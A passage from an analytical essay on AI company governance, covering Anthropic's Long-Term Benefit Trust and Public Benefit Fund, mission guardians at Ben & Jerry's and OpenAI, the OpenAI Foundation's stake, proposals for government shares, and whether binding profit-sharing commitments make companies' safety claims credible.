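The conditions for overriding the Trust have changed since Anthropic created it in 2023, when stockholders held that power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the Trust's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presented the Trust as an addition to the PBC form, with the power to elect a growing number of directors. The lawyers also explained that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. They called this "a kind of failsafe against the actions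 of the Voting Trustees", in a passage quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

The required supermajority rose over time. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated summary of the earlier charter, reports that one route required 75 percent of the voting power until November 2025, and after that either 85 percent or a vote that included 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock. Anthropic had amended the charter again by September 2026, and loops found that this version required the Trust's own consent, as well as several supermajorities, to turn the Trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares. Any way to dissolve the Trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October.

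Since the share sale, whether the commitment changes depends mainly on the founders and the employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Allowing this seems to be a main purpose of the employees' Class E shares. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the shares as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues.

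Outside investors have lost most of their influence. All the Class A shares together carry 49.9 percent of the general vote, and the founders own some of those shares, so no supermajority is possible without the founders. Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company after the offering and Google 13.4 percent, but neither has any general votes. An investor who thinks the trustees are acting unreasonably has to persuade four of the founders.

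For the public, this replaces one risk with another. Holders of 85 percent of the votes in a large company seldom agree, so the old failsafe would have been hard to use except in a disaster. Four founders and a workforce that already reports to them could organize much faster. Founders who have spent years talking about the dangers of AI may care more about the mission than a pension fund does, but they also care about the share price. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on November 20. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of that stake and would still have about $4 billion. The pledge also gives them an honorable reason to want a high share price, because it would mean more money for the causes they support.

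The override will probably become harder to use as the founders leave. The Class F share ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the Trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The board will also divide into three groups with three-year terms, which slows any attempt to replace it. Anthropic has also planned for the Trust losing its stock. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if someone not committed to the mission acquired the Class T share.

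None of these votes requires Anthropic to share its profits, although the company has put about 5 percent of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. If its charter did require a fixed payment to the public, the default rules would let the Trust's directors and the founders together repeal that requirement without a vote by the public.

### Guardians who do too much

The Trust is an example of what Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call mission guardians, people who do not answer to investors but can override them for the sake of a company's mission. A company might give such people a veto to stop shareholders from undoing a promise, but Fried and Reiter warn that this can hurt the mission as well as the investors.

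Fried and Reiter argue that a company can pay its managers more when profits rise, but nobody can measure the benefit to humanity well enough to pay the guardians of its mission according to it. Guardians who choose their own successors also don't have to fear dismissal. They can therefore follow an eccentric reading of the mission or pick a fight they can't win. Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. By their count, only three companies have given guardians this power over investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Double trouble happened at the first two.

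By 1999, stock in Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company known for its progressive politics, had fallen almost 50 percent from its peak. The consumer goods company Unilever bought the business in 2000 and, to get the deal, accepted an unusual board. Nine of its eleven members chose their own successors, and only those nine could remove one of the group. They had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and they directed the company's giving. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

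The two sides kept their disputes private for two decades. The directors had at least one apparent success. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan in 2008 to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after the directors objected that the closure would devastate the local economy.

In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided to end sales in the territories Israel captured in 1967, and the company announced that it would not renew the license of its Israeli distributor, Avi Zinger, at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live within the area Israel controls, so ending those sales probably meant leaving Israel altogether. Unilever wanted to stay. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion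 in a short period.

The boycott failed in June 2022, when Unilever settled a lawsuit with Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to expire. The settlement made him the permanent owner of the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued and won a settlement in which Unilever agreed to buy Palestinian almonds and give $5 million to human rights groups, but the two sides soon disagreed over which groups should get the money. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, and moved its ice cream brands into a separate company. That December, Ben & Jerry's introduced term limits for the board and removed its chair, Anuradha Mittal. Most of the other independent directors also left.

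Fried and Reiter treat this as a clear failure of guardians with too much power. Their account is thorough, though Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. The facts also support a different reading. The $10 billion loss is hard to blame on the boycott alone, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. The guardians' supposedly permanent seats turned out not to be permanent. The guardians also got the opposite of what they wanted because Unilever could sell the Israeli business over their objections. Directors with a real veto over that sale might have succeeded.

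In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members, including Altman and Brockman. On November 17 the other four dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board resigned. Many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

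Fried and Reiter count this as double trouble because the board nearly wiped out the investors and then lost its power to the man it had tried to remove. Some of the researchers who cared most about safety later left to start possible competitors. But it is unclear how much the directors were defending the mission. A law firm's review concluded in 2024 that they had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they worried about product safety or the pace of development. If that is right, the case shows that a board may struggle to remove a popular chief executive, which is also true of many companies without guardians.

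Other mission-controlled companies have avoided such crises. A charitable trust controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, and a foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. Both companies have outside investors, but Fried and Reiter explain that the missions of the trust and the foundation are closely aligned with those investors' interests. The Hershey trust needs money to run its school, so it normally wants the company to be profitable. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia also have mission-driven owners, but no outside investors who could come into conflict with them.

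This contrast is encouraging for a promise to share profits. A guardian who decides whether to release a dangerous model may have to destroy billions of dollars of value by blocking it. A guardian who collects a tenth of the profits for malaria nets wants those profits to be large, as shareholders do, and disagrees with them only about who gets that tenth.

### Guardians who do too little

Most critics of these structures have the opposite worry, that the company will drift from its social mission toward profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that this drift may be inevitable. It points to employees paid in shares, whom it calls "superstakeholders". They are essential to the company, can leave for a competitor, and get richer when the share price rises. Other scholars whom Fried and Reiter cite add that investors who provide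 money in stages can threaten to withhold the next payment, and that a valuable founder can resist the board.

In the earlier example of a $3 trillion company with a payment clause, if staff own a tenth of the shares, repealing the clause would make them about $15 billion richer, or $3 million each for a staff of 5,000. Guardians with a veto over the repeal could face a letter like the one OpenAI's employees signed, from people who could all find other jobs the same week. Anthropic's structure seems especially exposed to this pressure, because its employees hold the votes that the founders need to overrule the Trust. Class E shares carry no right to profits, but the people who vote them generally own other shares that do.

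Three cases are too few to show which worry is more serious. Even if only one in five guardian arrangements ever broke down, there would be about a 10 percent chance of two or more breakdowns among three companies. Breakdowns look less frequent when counted by year. Guardians had power at Ben & Jerry's for 21 years before the boycott and at OpenAI's for-profit business for nearly five before Altman's dismissal, and Anthropic has had its Trust for about three. That is roughly one open crisis every 15 years. A company might consider this tolerable, but a promise that comes due in 2045 has to last longer than 15 years.

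It is also easier to see when guardians do too much than when they do too little. The boycott and Altman's dismissal were widely reported. If Anthropic's trustees privately decided not to replace a director because they feared upsetting the staff, nobody outside would know. The record therefore probably overstates how often guardians do too much.

In both crises, the guardians seem to have had enough authority to make one dramatic decision but too little practical power to carry it through. Unilever controlled the budget and the chief executive at Ben & Jerry's, and OpenAI's employees could walk out. Fried and Reiter explain why these fights began, and the standard critique accounts for how they ended. Guardians might do better if their only job were to refuse consent when the company asks to cancel a payment. They wouldn't need to run anything, and employees would have less to fear from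 them than from a board that might fire the chief executive.

Fried and Reiter see Anthropic's old failsafe, which they call a "kill switch", as a sensible way to limit the damage guardians can do to investors, though they accept that it makes guardians more likely to do too little. They predict that few companies will ever again choose guardians whom investors can't remove. They add that guardians at one or two companies won't help society much, because competitors will take whatever profitable opportunities those companies give up. This is a serious problem for safety but a smaller one for profit sharing, because a company that donates part of its profit has already won the business, though it may still pay more for capital.

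### Allowing corrections without allowing escape

If nobody can change a commitment, it may outlive its purpose, but if insiders can change it, it protects the public very little. Suppose a charter permanently sends a tenth of a company's profits to a fund against malaria, and scientists eradicate the disease in 2040. The company would have to keep paying tens of billions of dollars a year to fight a disease that no longer exists. But if the board could redirect the money whenever it judged that circumstances had changed, it might serve the company's own interests by spending the money on free subscriptions to the company's chatbot.

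Under an old charity law doctrine called *cy pres*, a court can apply money to a similar purpose when the original charitable purpose becomes impossible or impractical. The court has no stake in the result, and the money remains charitable. A company could copy this by letting an independent body change the recipient fairly freely, but allowing cuts to the amount only with the consent of someone who gains nothing from them.

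It is hard to find the right person to approve changes to the commitment. A charity that receives the gains may need money now and sell a large future claim for a small immediate payment. OpenAI's nonprofit may have done this when it gave up its claim to profits above the caps. An elected attorney general doesn't need the money but may not want to be blamed if the company fails. OpenAI's restructuring agreements are a test of this, because the attorneys general who negotiated them could also agree to loosen them. If OpenAI's structure makes a stock market listing difficult, "it wouldn't surprise me" if the company asked them to do so, said one expert quoted in Fortune (2026).

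The charter could instead let shareholders repeal the payment clause but delay the effect for ten years, which costs less and doesn't depend on an outsider's wisdom. If the payment is a steady $10 billion a year and investors discount the future at 10 percent, immediate repeal is worth $100 billion to them, while repeal with a ten-year delay is worth about $39 billion. Shareholders who vote for repeal may also have sold their shares before it takes effect. But AI companies expect their profits to grow. If the payment grows by 8 percent a year, the delay removes only about 17 percent of the gain from repeal, so shareholders in a fast-growing company would still have a strong reason to vote for it. The delay also has to cover mergers and moves to another state, or the company could escape the way Avatex tried to.

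## Shares set aside for the public

A company can avoid much of the fight over repeal by giving the public shares now instead of promising money later. Suppose a company promises in 2027 to pay a charity 5 percent of whatever it distributes to shareholders. If it distributes $40 billion in 2045, it owes the charity $2 billion, and its shareholders would be $2 billion richer if they could cancel the promise. If the company instead gives the charity 5 percent of its shares in 2027, the charity receives its $2 billion as a shareholder, and there is no separate promise to cancel. A company normally has to pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so directors can't pay the other shareholders their $38 billion without paying the charity its $2 billion.

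The charity also gains a shareholder's legal rights. If it owns 5 percent of a public benefit corporation, it has more than the 2 percent needed to sue over the directors' balancing duty, whereas a member of the public can't sue over a broken promise to humanity. If the shares trade on a stock exchange, the charity can sell some whenever it needs cash, even if the company never pays a dividend.

A transfer doesn't protect the charity from dilution. If the company issues 3 percent more shares every year for 20 years, a 5 percent stake shrinks to 2.8 percent. This may not hurt the charity if the company sells the new shares at a fair price and invests the money well, because the charity then owns a smaller part of a bigger company. Dilution does hurt the charity if insiders get the new shares for less than a fair price.

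The result also depends on who controls the recipient and what it must do with the money. A recipient that the company controls might return the shares or hold them for decades without helping anyone, while an independent charity with a narrow purpose has no reason to return them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set shares aside, and they differ most on this point.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

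On October 18, 2026, a month before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a fund that would hold 5 percent of its stock. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic committed not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations in any country. That commitment doesn't cover the company's other money, and Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

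The announcement made the 5 percent "subject to stockholder approval". Eight days later, the company reported in its registration statement that it had already contributed the shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compared the two documents and found no mention of a stockholder vote in the second. The final prospectus of November 19 also treats the contribution as complete, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese news report. It is unclear whether stockholders approved the contribution. They may have done so privately, since the stockholders of a private company can usually approve an action in writing, without a meeting.

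The fund received 846,840,960 of the non-voting Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83. Their value was $94 billion when the stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading, and $74 billion two trading days later, when it closed at $87.64.

The 5 percent refers to Anthropic's fully diluted shares on June 30, 2026, a count that includes shares people could acquire later, such as by exercising options. Anthropic (2026) has since announced the sale of 956 million new shares in its public offering, and the underwriters then bought another 147 million. Zinner reports that suppliers and other business partners bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale at the same time. If they paid the offering price, the fund's stake has fallen to roughly 4.6 percent. This doesn't make the public poorer, because Anthropic received about $117 billion for the new shares.

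### Whether Anthropic could take the shares back

Anthropic can probably take back the fund's shares, at least until it adopts rules that prevent this, because the fund is a limited liability company that it wholly owns. Under Delaware's default rules, the sole owner of an LLC can have it hand over its assets, or can close it and keep whatever is left after paying its creditors. An LLC's operating agreement can forbid this, but a sole owner can normally rewrite the agreement unless it has given someone else a veto. Anthropic has not announced any such restriction.

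Anthropic's registration statement, which Token Runner quotes, describes the shares as "legally outstanding" but not outstanding "for accounting purposes while held by our wholly owned subsidiary". This makes sense, because if a company owns a fund that holds a twentieth of its shares, the other shareholders still own the whole company between them. The transfer is closer to setting money aside than to making a gift, since those shareholders give up nothing until the fund passes the shares, or the money from selling them, to someone else.

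For now, Anthropic's board decides what the fund gives away. Once the board approves a governance structure, that power will pass to four managers. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, are co-founders of Anthropic. The fourth, Neil Buddy Shah, chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He also runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity that expands medical care in poorer countries, so he has experience in spending charitable money well. But none of the four is independent of Anthropic as a trustee of an outside charity would be.

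Anthropic chose an LLC over a tax-exempt charity because an LLC can switch easily between different forms of giving. For example, an LLC can send checks to every former call-center worker. A charity can help those in need, but it may struggle to justify paying those who have found better jobs. But LLCs face weaker oversight. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) cites an Associated Press report that LLCs have to disclose less than charitable foundations. Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, told the AP that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess.

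Because the fund isn't a charity, its assets have no charitable purpose for a state attorney general to protect. If the board decided in 2030 to sell the shares and spend the money on data centers, the main obstacle would be embarrassment, since shareholders would have little reason to object and the public would have no standing to sue.

Anthropic could fix most of these problems without giving up the flexibility it wants. The fund's operating agreement could bar the fund from returning shares to Anthropic, let an outside body veto any change to that rule, and give a named charity the right to sue. The details of the fund's governance will matter more than the size of the stake, and Anthropic expects to publish them in the coming months.

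### What the fund would own after a tenfold rise

Anthropic can also add to the fund as the company grows. It compares this to the common practice at technology companies of giving executives more stock as the share price rises, but plans to direct that stock to the public instead. The October announcement described an additional 2 percent "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline", which can be read in two very different ways.

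Suppose the share price rises tenfold, from $83 to $830. If every step is measured from the offering price, the fund qualifies for more shares when the price reaches 1.5 times that amount, then 2 times, 2.5 times and so on. That makes (10 − 1) / 0.5 = 18 steps. At 2 percent each, they add 36 percentage points to the original 5, for a total of up to 41 percent.

If each step is instead 50 percent above the previous one, the fund qualifies at $124.50, $186.75, $280.13, $420.19 and $630.28. The sixth step, at about $945, is above $830, so the fund doesn't reach it. The five steps add 10 percentage points, for a total of up to 15 percent.

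The registration statement supports the second reading. It lets the board issue more shares each time the price rises "50% above the prior share price milestone", starting from the offering price. A brief spike is not enough, because the stock must also have closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and its average price over the ten days before the new shares are issued must be above the milestone too.

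Even 15 percent is slightly too high, because the new shares dilute the fund's older ones. Each step lets the board issue up to 2 percent of the shares that already exist, so after n steps the fund owns

1 − 0.95 / 1.02ⁿ

of the company, if nothing else changes the number of shares. With five steps, that is about 14 percent. The table uses a company worth $15 trillion, ten times Anthropic's value at its offering price:

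| What happens | Steps | Simple total | Actual stake | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board adds nothing | 0 | 5% | 5% | $750 billion |
| Each step is 50% above the last | 5 | 15% | 14% | $2.1 trillion |
| Each step is measured from the baseline | 18 | 41% | 33.5% | $5 trillion |

The first row matters most because the board may add up to 2 percent at each step but never has to add anything. The difference between a generous board and a stingy one is more than $1.3 trillion, and outsiders could not claim it.

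Shareholders would have less reason to resist than the total suggests. If the share price rises by half and the board then gives the fund another 2 percent, their holdings are still worth 47 percent more than before. They also bought their shares from a prospectus that described the plan, so they would have little basis for claiming surprise. An automatic rule on the same terms would have been much better for the public, and it probably wouldn't have lowered the offering price by much. Under a discretionary rule, the directors must decide again at each step, and the 2 percent is worth more each time, reaching roughly $230 billion at the fifth step.

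### What the founders and employees have pledged

In its announcement, Anthropic counts "roughly 20%" of its shares as dedicated to the public good. The fund accounts for only a quarter of this. The rest comes from pledges by the founders and employees, and from company matching of employee donations.

When they started the company, the seven co-founders pledged to donate 80 percent of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values those pledges at $112 billion at the offering price, about $40 billion more than the fund's shares were worth. The pledges make up about 8 of the 20 percentage points. But the registration statement calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that do not legally bind anyone (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much, or to whom.

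Some charitable pledges are binding without consideration, but the founders' pledge probably isn't, because they didn't promise the money to any particular charity and the prospectus warns everyone not to rely on the pledge. A founder could change her mind, lose shares in a divorce, or die and leave everything to her children. She could prevent all three by moving the shares into a charitable foundation now, but she may have to wait, because an agreement with the underwriters stops the founders from selling most of their shares for up to a year after the offering.

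There is some reason to expect the founders to keep their pledge. They made it when the shares were worth very little, have repeated it in public for years, and would each still have billions of dollars after fulfilling it. But other wealthy people have been slow to act on similar promises, and $112 billion is a large sum to depend on seven people voluntarily keeping their word.

The employee program is less well known but has already moved some shares. About half of Anthropic's staff take part. The company matches pledges from longer-serving employees three to one and pledges from newer employees one to one. If an early engineer pledges $1 million of stock, charities should eventually get $4 million. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matching shares at $95 a share.

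Anthropic recorded an expense of $541 million for the matching program in 2025 and $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6 percent of its operating expenses. It has also issued tens of millions of Class N shares to match donations. Once a charity owns those shares, neither the employee nor Anthropic can take them back, so they are the part of the 20 percent closest to a completed gift. It is less clear whether an employee who has pledged shares but not yet handed them over could still back out.

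The four commitments compare as follows, at the offering price:

| Commitment | Approximate value | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's first 5% | $70 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and can probably take the shares back |
| Later additions to the fund | Up to 2% of the company at each step | The board can decline every time |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each founder can revoke |
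| Employee pledges and matching | $66 billion | Nothing, for shares that charities already own |

Charities will have to wait for much of this money. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. When they can, some will use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The donor can't take the money back, but no law requires the account to pay out anything in a given year, so the public could wait a long time to benefit after the gift is legally complete.

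### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

The OpenAI Foundation has a much stronger claim to its shares than Anthropic's fund does. It is a separate charity, so OpenAI's business can't simply take the shares back, and two attorneys general can sue if the Foundation's directors give them away. The Foundation got its initial 26 percent stake and its warrant for more shares when it gave up its claim to profits above the investors' caps.

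In December 2026, The New York Times reported the Foundation's wealth as $167 billion, a figure from a tax filing that describes the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides it into about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to receive more shares. The shares alone were worth roughly $130 billion at the restructuring, so they had gained only about 8 percent by the end of 2025.

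The Foundation is probably richer now. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 22.3 percent stake would be worth $190 billion, without counting the warrant. The warrant gives the Foundation more stock only if the share price rises more than tenfold, yet at the end of 2025 it was already valued at almost a fifth as much as the shares. Whoever valued it evidently thought there was more than a negligible chance of the extreme success that the profit cap was meant for.

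The Foundation has so far spent very little of this wealth. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, puts its 2025 grants at about $41 million, to more than 200 organizations. In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in curing diseases, helping people whose jobs AI affects, making society more resilient to AI, and community programs. By early December it was roughly on schedule, having approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

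The schedule may not be ambitious enough. A billion dollars is 0.6 percent of $167 billion. American law requires most private foundations to distribute about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, and at that rate the Foundation would spend more than $8 billion. If its shares gain even 10 percent in a year, their value will rise by about $14 billion while the Foundation spends $1 billion.

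The Foundation has some good reasons to go slowly. Nearly all its wealth is OpenAI stock, which isn't publicly traded, so it can't sell billions of dollars of shares as easily as the Gates Foundation could. An organization that gave away $41 million last year would also probably waste a lot of money if it tried to give away $8 billion this year. And if OpenAI's value keeps rising quickly, a share sold in 2036 may pay for far more medicine than one sold today.

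That last reason is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's argument that the restructuring would give the nonprofit money before AGI arrives. If the Foundation keeps nearly all its shares until after AGI arrives, it gave up the profits above the caps for an advantage it hardly used. It is also taking a large risk, because a charity with almost all its wealth in one AI company could lose most of it in a crash. Selling some shares would reduce that risk, and the Foundation would keep its separate right to appoint the company's directors. It would also have less financial reason to let OpenAI release a dangerous model.

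The Foundation could answer these objections without spending $8 billion immediately. It could publish a spending schedule that rises to 5 percent over several years, and start selling shares when OpenAI goes public. Without a schedule, the public can't tell whether the Foundation is preparing to spend its money or accumulating it.

### Giving the government a share

A government could hold the shares instead of a charity or a company's own fund. One proposal would give the US government 5 percent of AI companies. At the valuations above, 5 percent of OpenAI is worth about $43 billion and 5 percent of Anthropic about $75 billion. If the government sold both stakes, it could make a single payment of roughly $350 to each American.

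In April 2026, an OpenAI policy paper, summarized by EconoTimes, outlined a related idea: a Public Wealth Fund that would own a wide range of investments, including AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could distribute the returns to citizens. This would help people who own no stocks and so gain nothing when the market rises. But the paper did not settle how to finance the fund. Any plan for a government stake has the same problem, because someone has to provide the shares.

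OpenAI could issue new shares to the government, which would reduce every existing owner's stake by a twentieth. The Foundation would bear about $9.5 billion of the $43 billion cost, so more than a fifth of the money would come from a charity that is already supposed to serve the public.

If the Foundation donated the shares itself, the public as a whole would gain nothing. Its stake would fall from about 22 percent to 17 percent, and wealth that the law reserves for humanity would go to the government of one country. The Foundation's directors would probably breach their duties if they agreed to this without strict limits on how the government used the money. Anthropic's fund could give its shares to the government much more easily, since it isn't a charity. But Anthropic would then be sharing no more than the 5 percent it had already set aside, and displaced workers in Manila would lose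 their chance of receiving any of it.

The government could also take the shares from investors and employees. Unless they agreed, the Constitution would probably require it to pay them a fair price, so the government would be making an investment and the companies would have given the public nothing. A new tax would raise money from the same people with far less legal trouble.

The federal government already has something like a stake in every profitable American company, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. Setting aside 5 percent of the shares for the public would increase that stake by less than a quarter. The main advantage of shares is that the public can benefit sooner. OpenAI may pay little tax for years while it invests in data centers, but its shares are valuable now because investors expect future profits.

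The usual objection to government ownership is that the government also regulates these companies and would go easy on them if it held shares. With a 5 percent stake, this concern seems modest. If regulators delayed a dangerous model and OpenAI lost a tenth of its value, the government would lose about $4 billion, a tiny fraction of what it spends in a year. The concern would be more serious if the government sent every household a yearly check from its AI shares, because politicians would then answer to millions of voters whenever a safety rule made the check smaller.

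## Whether a binding commitment makes a company's claims believable

An AI company asks the public to trust its promises about what it will do, such as delaying a dangerous model or keeping its products affordable. One argument for the Windfall Clause and similar legal commitments is that a company bound to share its profits has less reason to break its other promises. The argument has some force if the commitment removes most of the reward for building very powerful AI first. The commitments companies have made so far mostly remove much less of that reward, and outsiders cannot fully inspect some of them.

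### How a promise becomes credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the person who made it worse off. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained how people make such promises, using the example of a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to accept $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so the buyer gains little by insisting that he won't go higher. Instead, he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller can see that he would rather walk away.

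The bet works only if the buyer can't cancel it and the seller knows about it. Schelling noticed that the seller can still offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and the third party may accept because he otherwise expects to win nothing. A company's promise to a charity has the same weakness. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, traded its claim under the profit cap for shares. Schelling suggested betting with many people, who would be hard to bring together, or with an institution that depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. An AI company could owe its payments to fifty charities in different countries instead of one.

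A promise can also fail when the person who made it was sincere and has learned nothing new since. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the example of a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defenses. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best policy, and people who foresee this build anyway. A promise to share profits has the same problem, because by the time the money is due, the company has already benefited from the goodwill it created.

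In a 1983 article on credible commitments, Oliver Williamson described how businesses use the equivalent of hostages. One side hands over something valuable and loses it if it breaks the deal. But a holder who wants to keep the hostage has a reason to invent a breach, so the best hostage matters a great deal to the giver and very little to the holder. An AI company might deposit $10 billion that goes to a charity if the company breaks a safety promise. The charity would then have a reason to claim a breach, so someone else should decide whether one occurred.

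Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that people trust nonprofits because the law forbids a nonprofit to distribute its profits to the people who control it, rather than because of any particular promise. Someone in Chicago who pays for famine relief abroad can't check whether the food arrives. A business could send less food and pay the savings to its owners, but the people who control a nonprofit have less to gain from cheating the donor. OpenAI's founders relied on similar reasoning when they chose a nonprofit in 2015. The protection is weaker now that investors and employees own most of the business the nonprofit controls.

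### What a signature reveals

A commitment changes what a company will do, while a signal helps outsiders judge what the company is already like. Michael Spence's 1973 study of the job market gives the standard test for a signal. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if she learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find it much harder to get one.

The Windfall Clause does badly on this test because its legal defense is that signing costs little. In the 2019 example, the expected cost was about $649 million. Suppose one company intends to pay, while another thinks it has an even chance of avoiding payment and so expects to lose only about $325 million. If signing brings $1 billion in goodwill, both companies sign, and the public can't tell which one intends to pay. If it brings only $500 million, the company that hopes to avoid payment still gains by signing.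 The company that intends to pay would lose money, so it would sign only if its directors also valued the good that the donations would do. A signature could then be weak evidence that a company hopes to avoid paying.

But a promise can bind a company without revealing anything about it. Schelling's buyer makes it too expensive for himself to give in, which doesn't prove he is stubborn. If a court can force an AI company to pay $190 billion in 2045, it doesn't matter much whether the directors who signed were generous.

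This answers the objection, but it makes the promise depend entirely on enforcement, which is weakest in the years before the windfall. The public can't rely on the company's good character instead, because signing the commitment was not evidence of it.

### From one promise to a company's other claims

The argument for trusting a company that has legally bound itself is that the commitment removes the reward for misconduct and outsiders can see this, so they have good reason to believe the company's claims about its future behavior.

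Most commitments remove only a small part of the reward. Suppose a company that earns $2 trillion a year could earn another $100 billion by skipping several months of safety tests. At the Windfall Clause's 20 percent rate, the company would keep $80 billion of that. OpenAI's profit cap removed the whole reward, but only for investors who had reached the cap.

People also break promises for reasons other than money. An executive may want power, and a researcher may want to be the first to build AGI. Some failures are mistakes. The OpenAI staff who let a suspicious evaluation continue in June 2026 may have misjudged the danger, and a promise to donate profits doesn't make anyone better at judging danger.

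Outsiders also often can't see how strong a commitment is. Schelling called a commitment that the other side can't see and understand a "needless surrender of flexibility." In its review of AI companies' structures, the Future of Life Institute (2025) called the size of OpenAI's cap "not transparent." xAI gave up its benefit corporation status without announcing it. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic's fund isn't a nonprofit foundation, which would have to file public tax returns. Even when a company publishes a document, the wording may leave a lot open. According to the headline of the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the company's share-sale filing "gives it wiggle room."

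Even a strong and visible commitment supports only some of a company's claims. If a company must pay a tenth of its profits to a health fund, people have reason to believe it will pay, but much less reason to believe what it says about privacy or prices. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, gives an example from OpenAI. In May 2024 Altman described advertising as "a last resort" for the company, and in January 2026 OpenAI announced personalized ads. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI on both dates, but none of the company's legal commitments ruled out advertising. Abiri concludes that history gives little reason to expect corporate ethics to survive pressure for earnings. One reversal is weak evidence for so broad a claim, but it does show that a company's stated preference is different from an obligation.

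### A model of companies racing to build AI

The strongest argument that sharing profits would change companies' conduct comes from a mathematical model. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study whether companies racing to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society irreversibly, would take fewer risks if they had all promised to give away part of the profits from winning.

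The analysis starts from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each company has a randomly drawn capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a company down, so the company with the highest *c* − *s* wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* measures how much a company minds losing. At *e* = 0, a company is just as happy for a rival to win, and at *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

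Suppose there are two companies, the leader is ahead by 0.2, both know this, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other company can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − 0.2, so its expected payoff from winning is about *s* − 0.2. If it accepts defeat, it expects 0.5*s*. It will therefore try to overtake if

*s* − 0.2 > 0.5*s*, so *s* > 0.4.

The leader can't raise its safety above 0.4 without losing its lead, so it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

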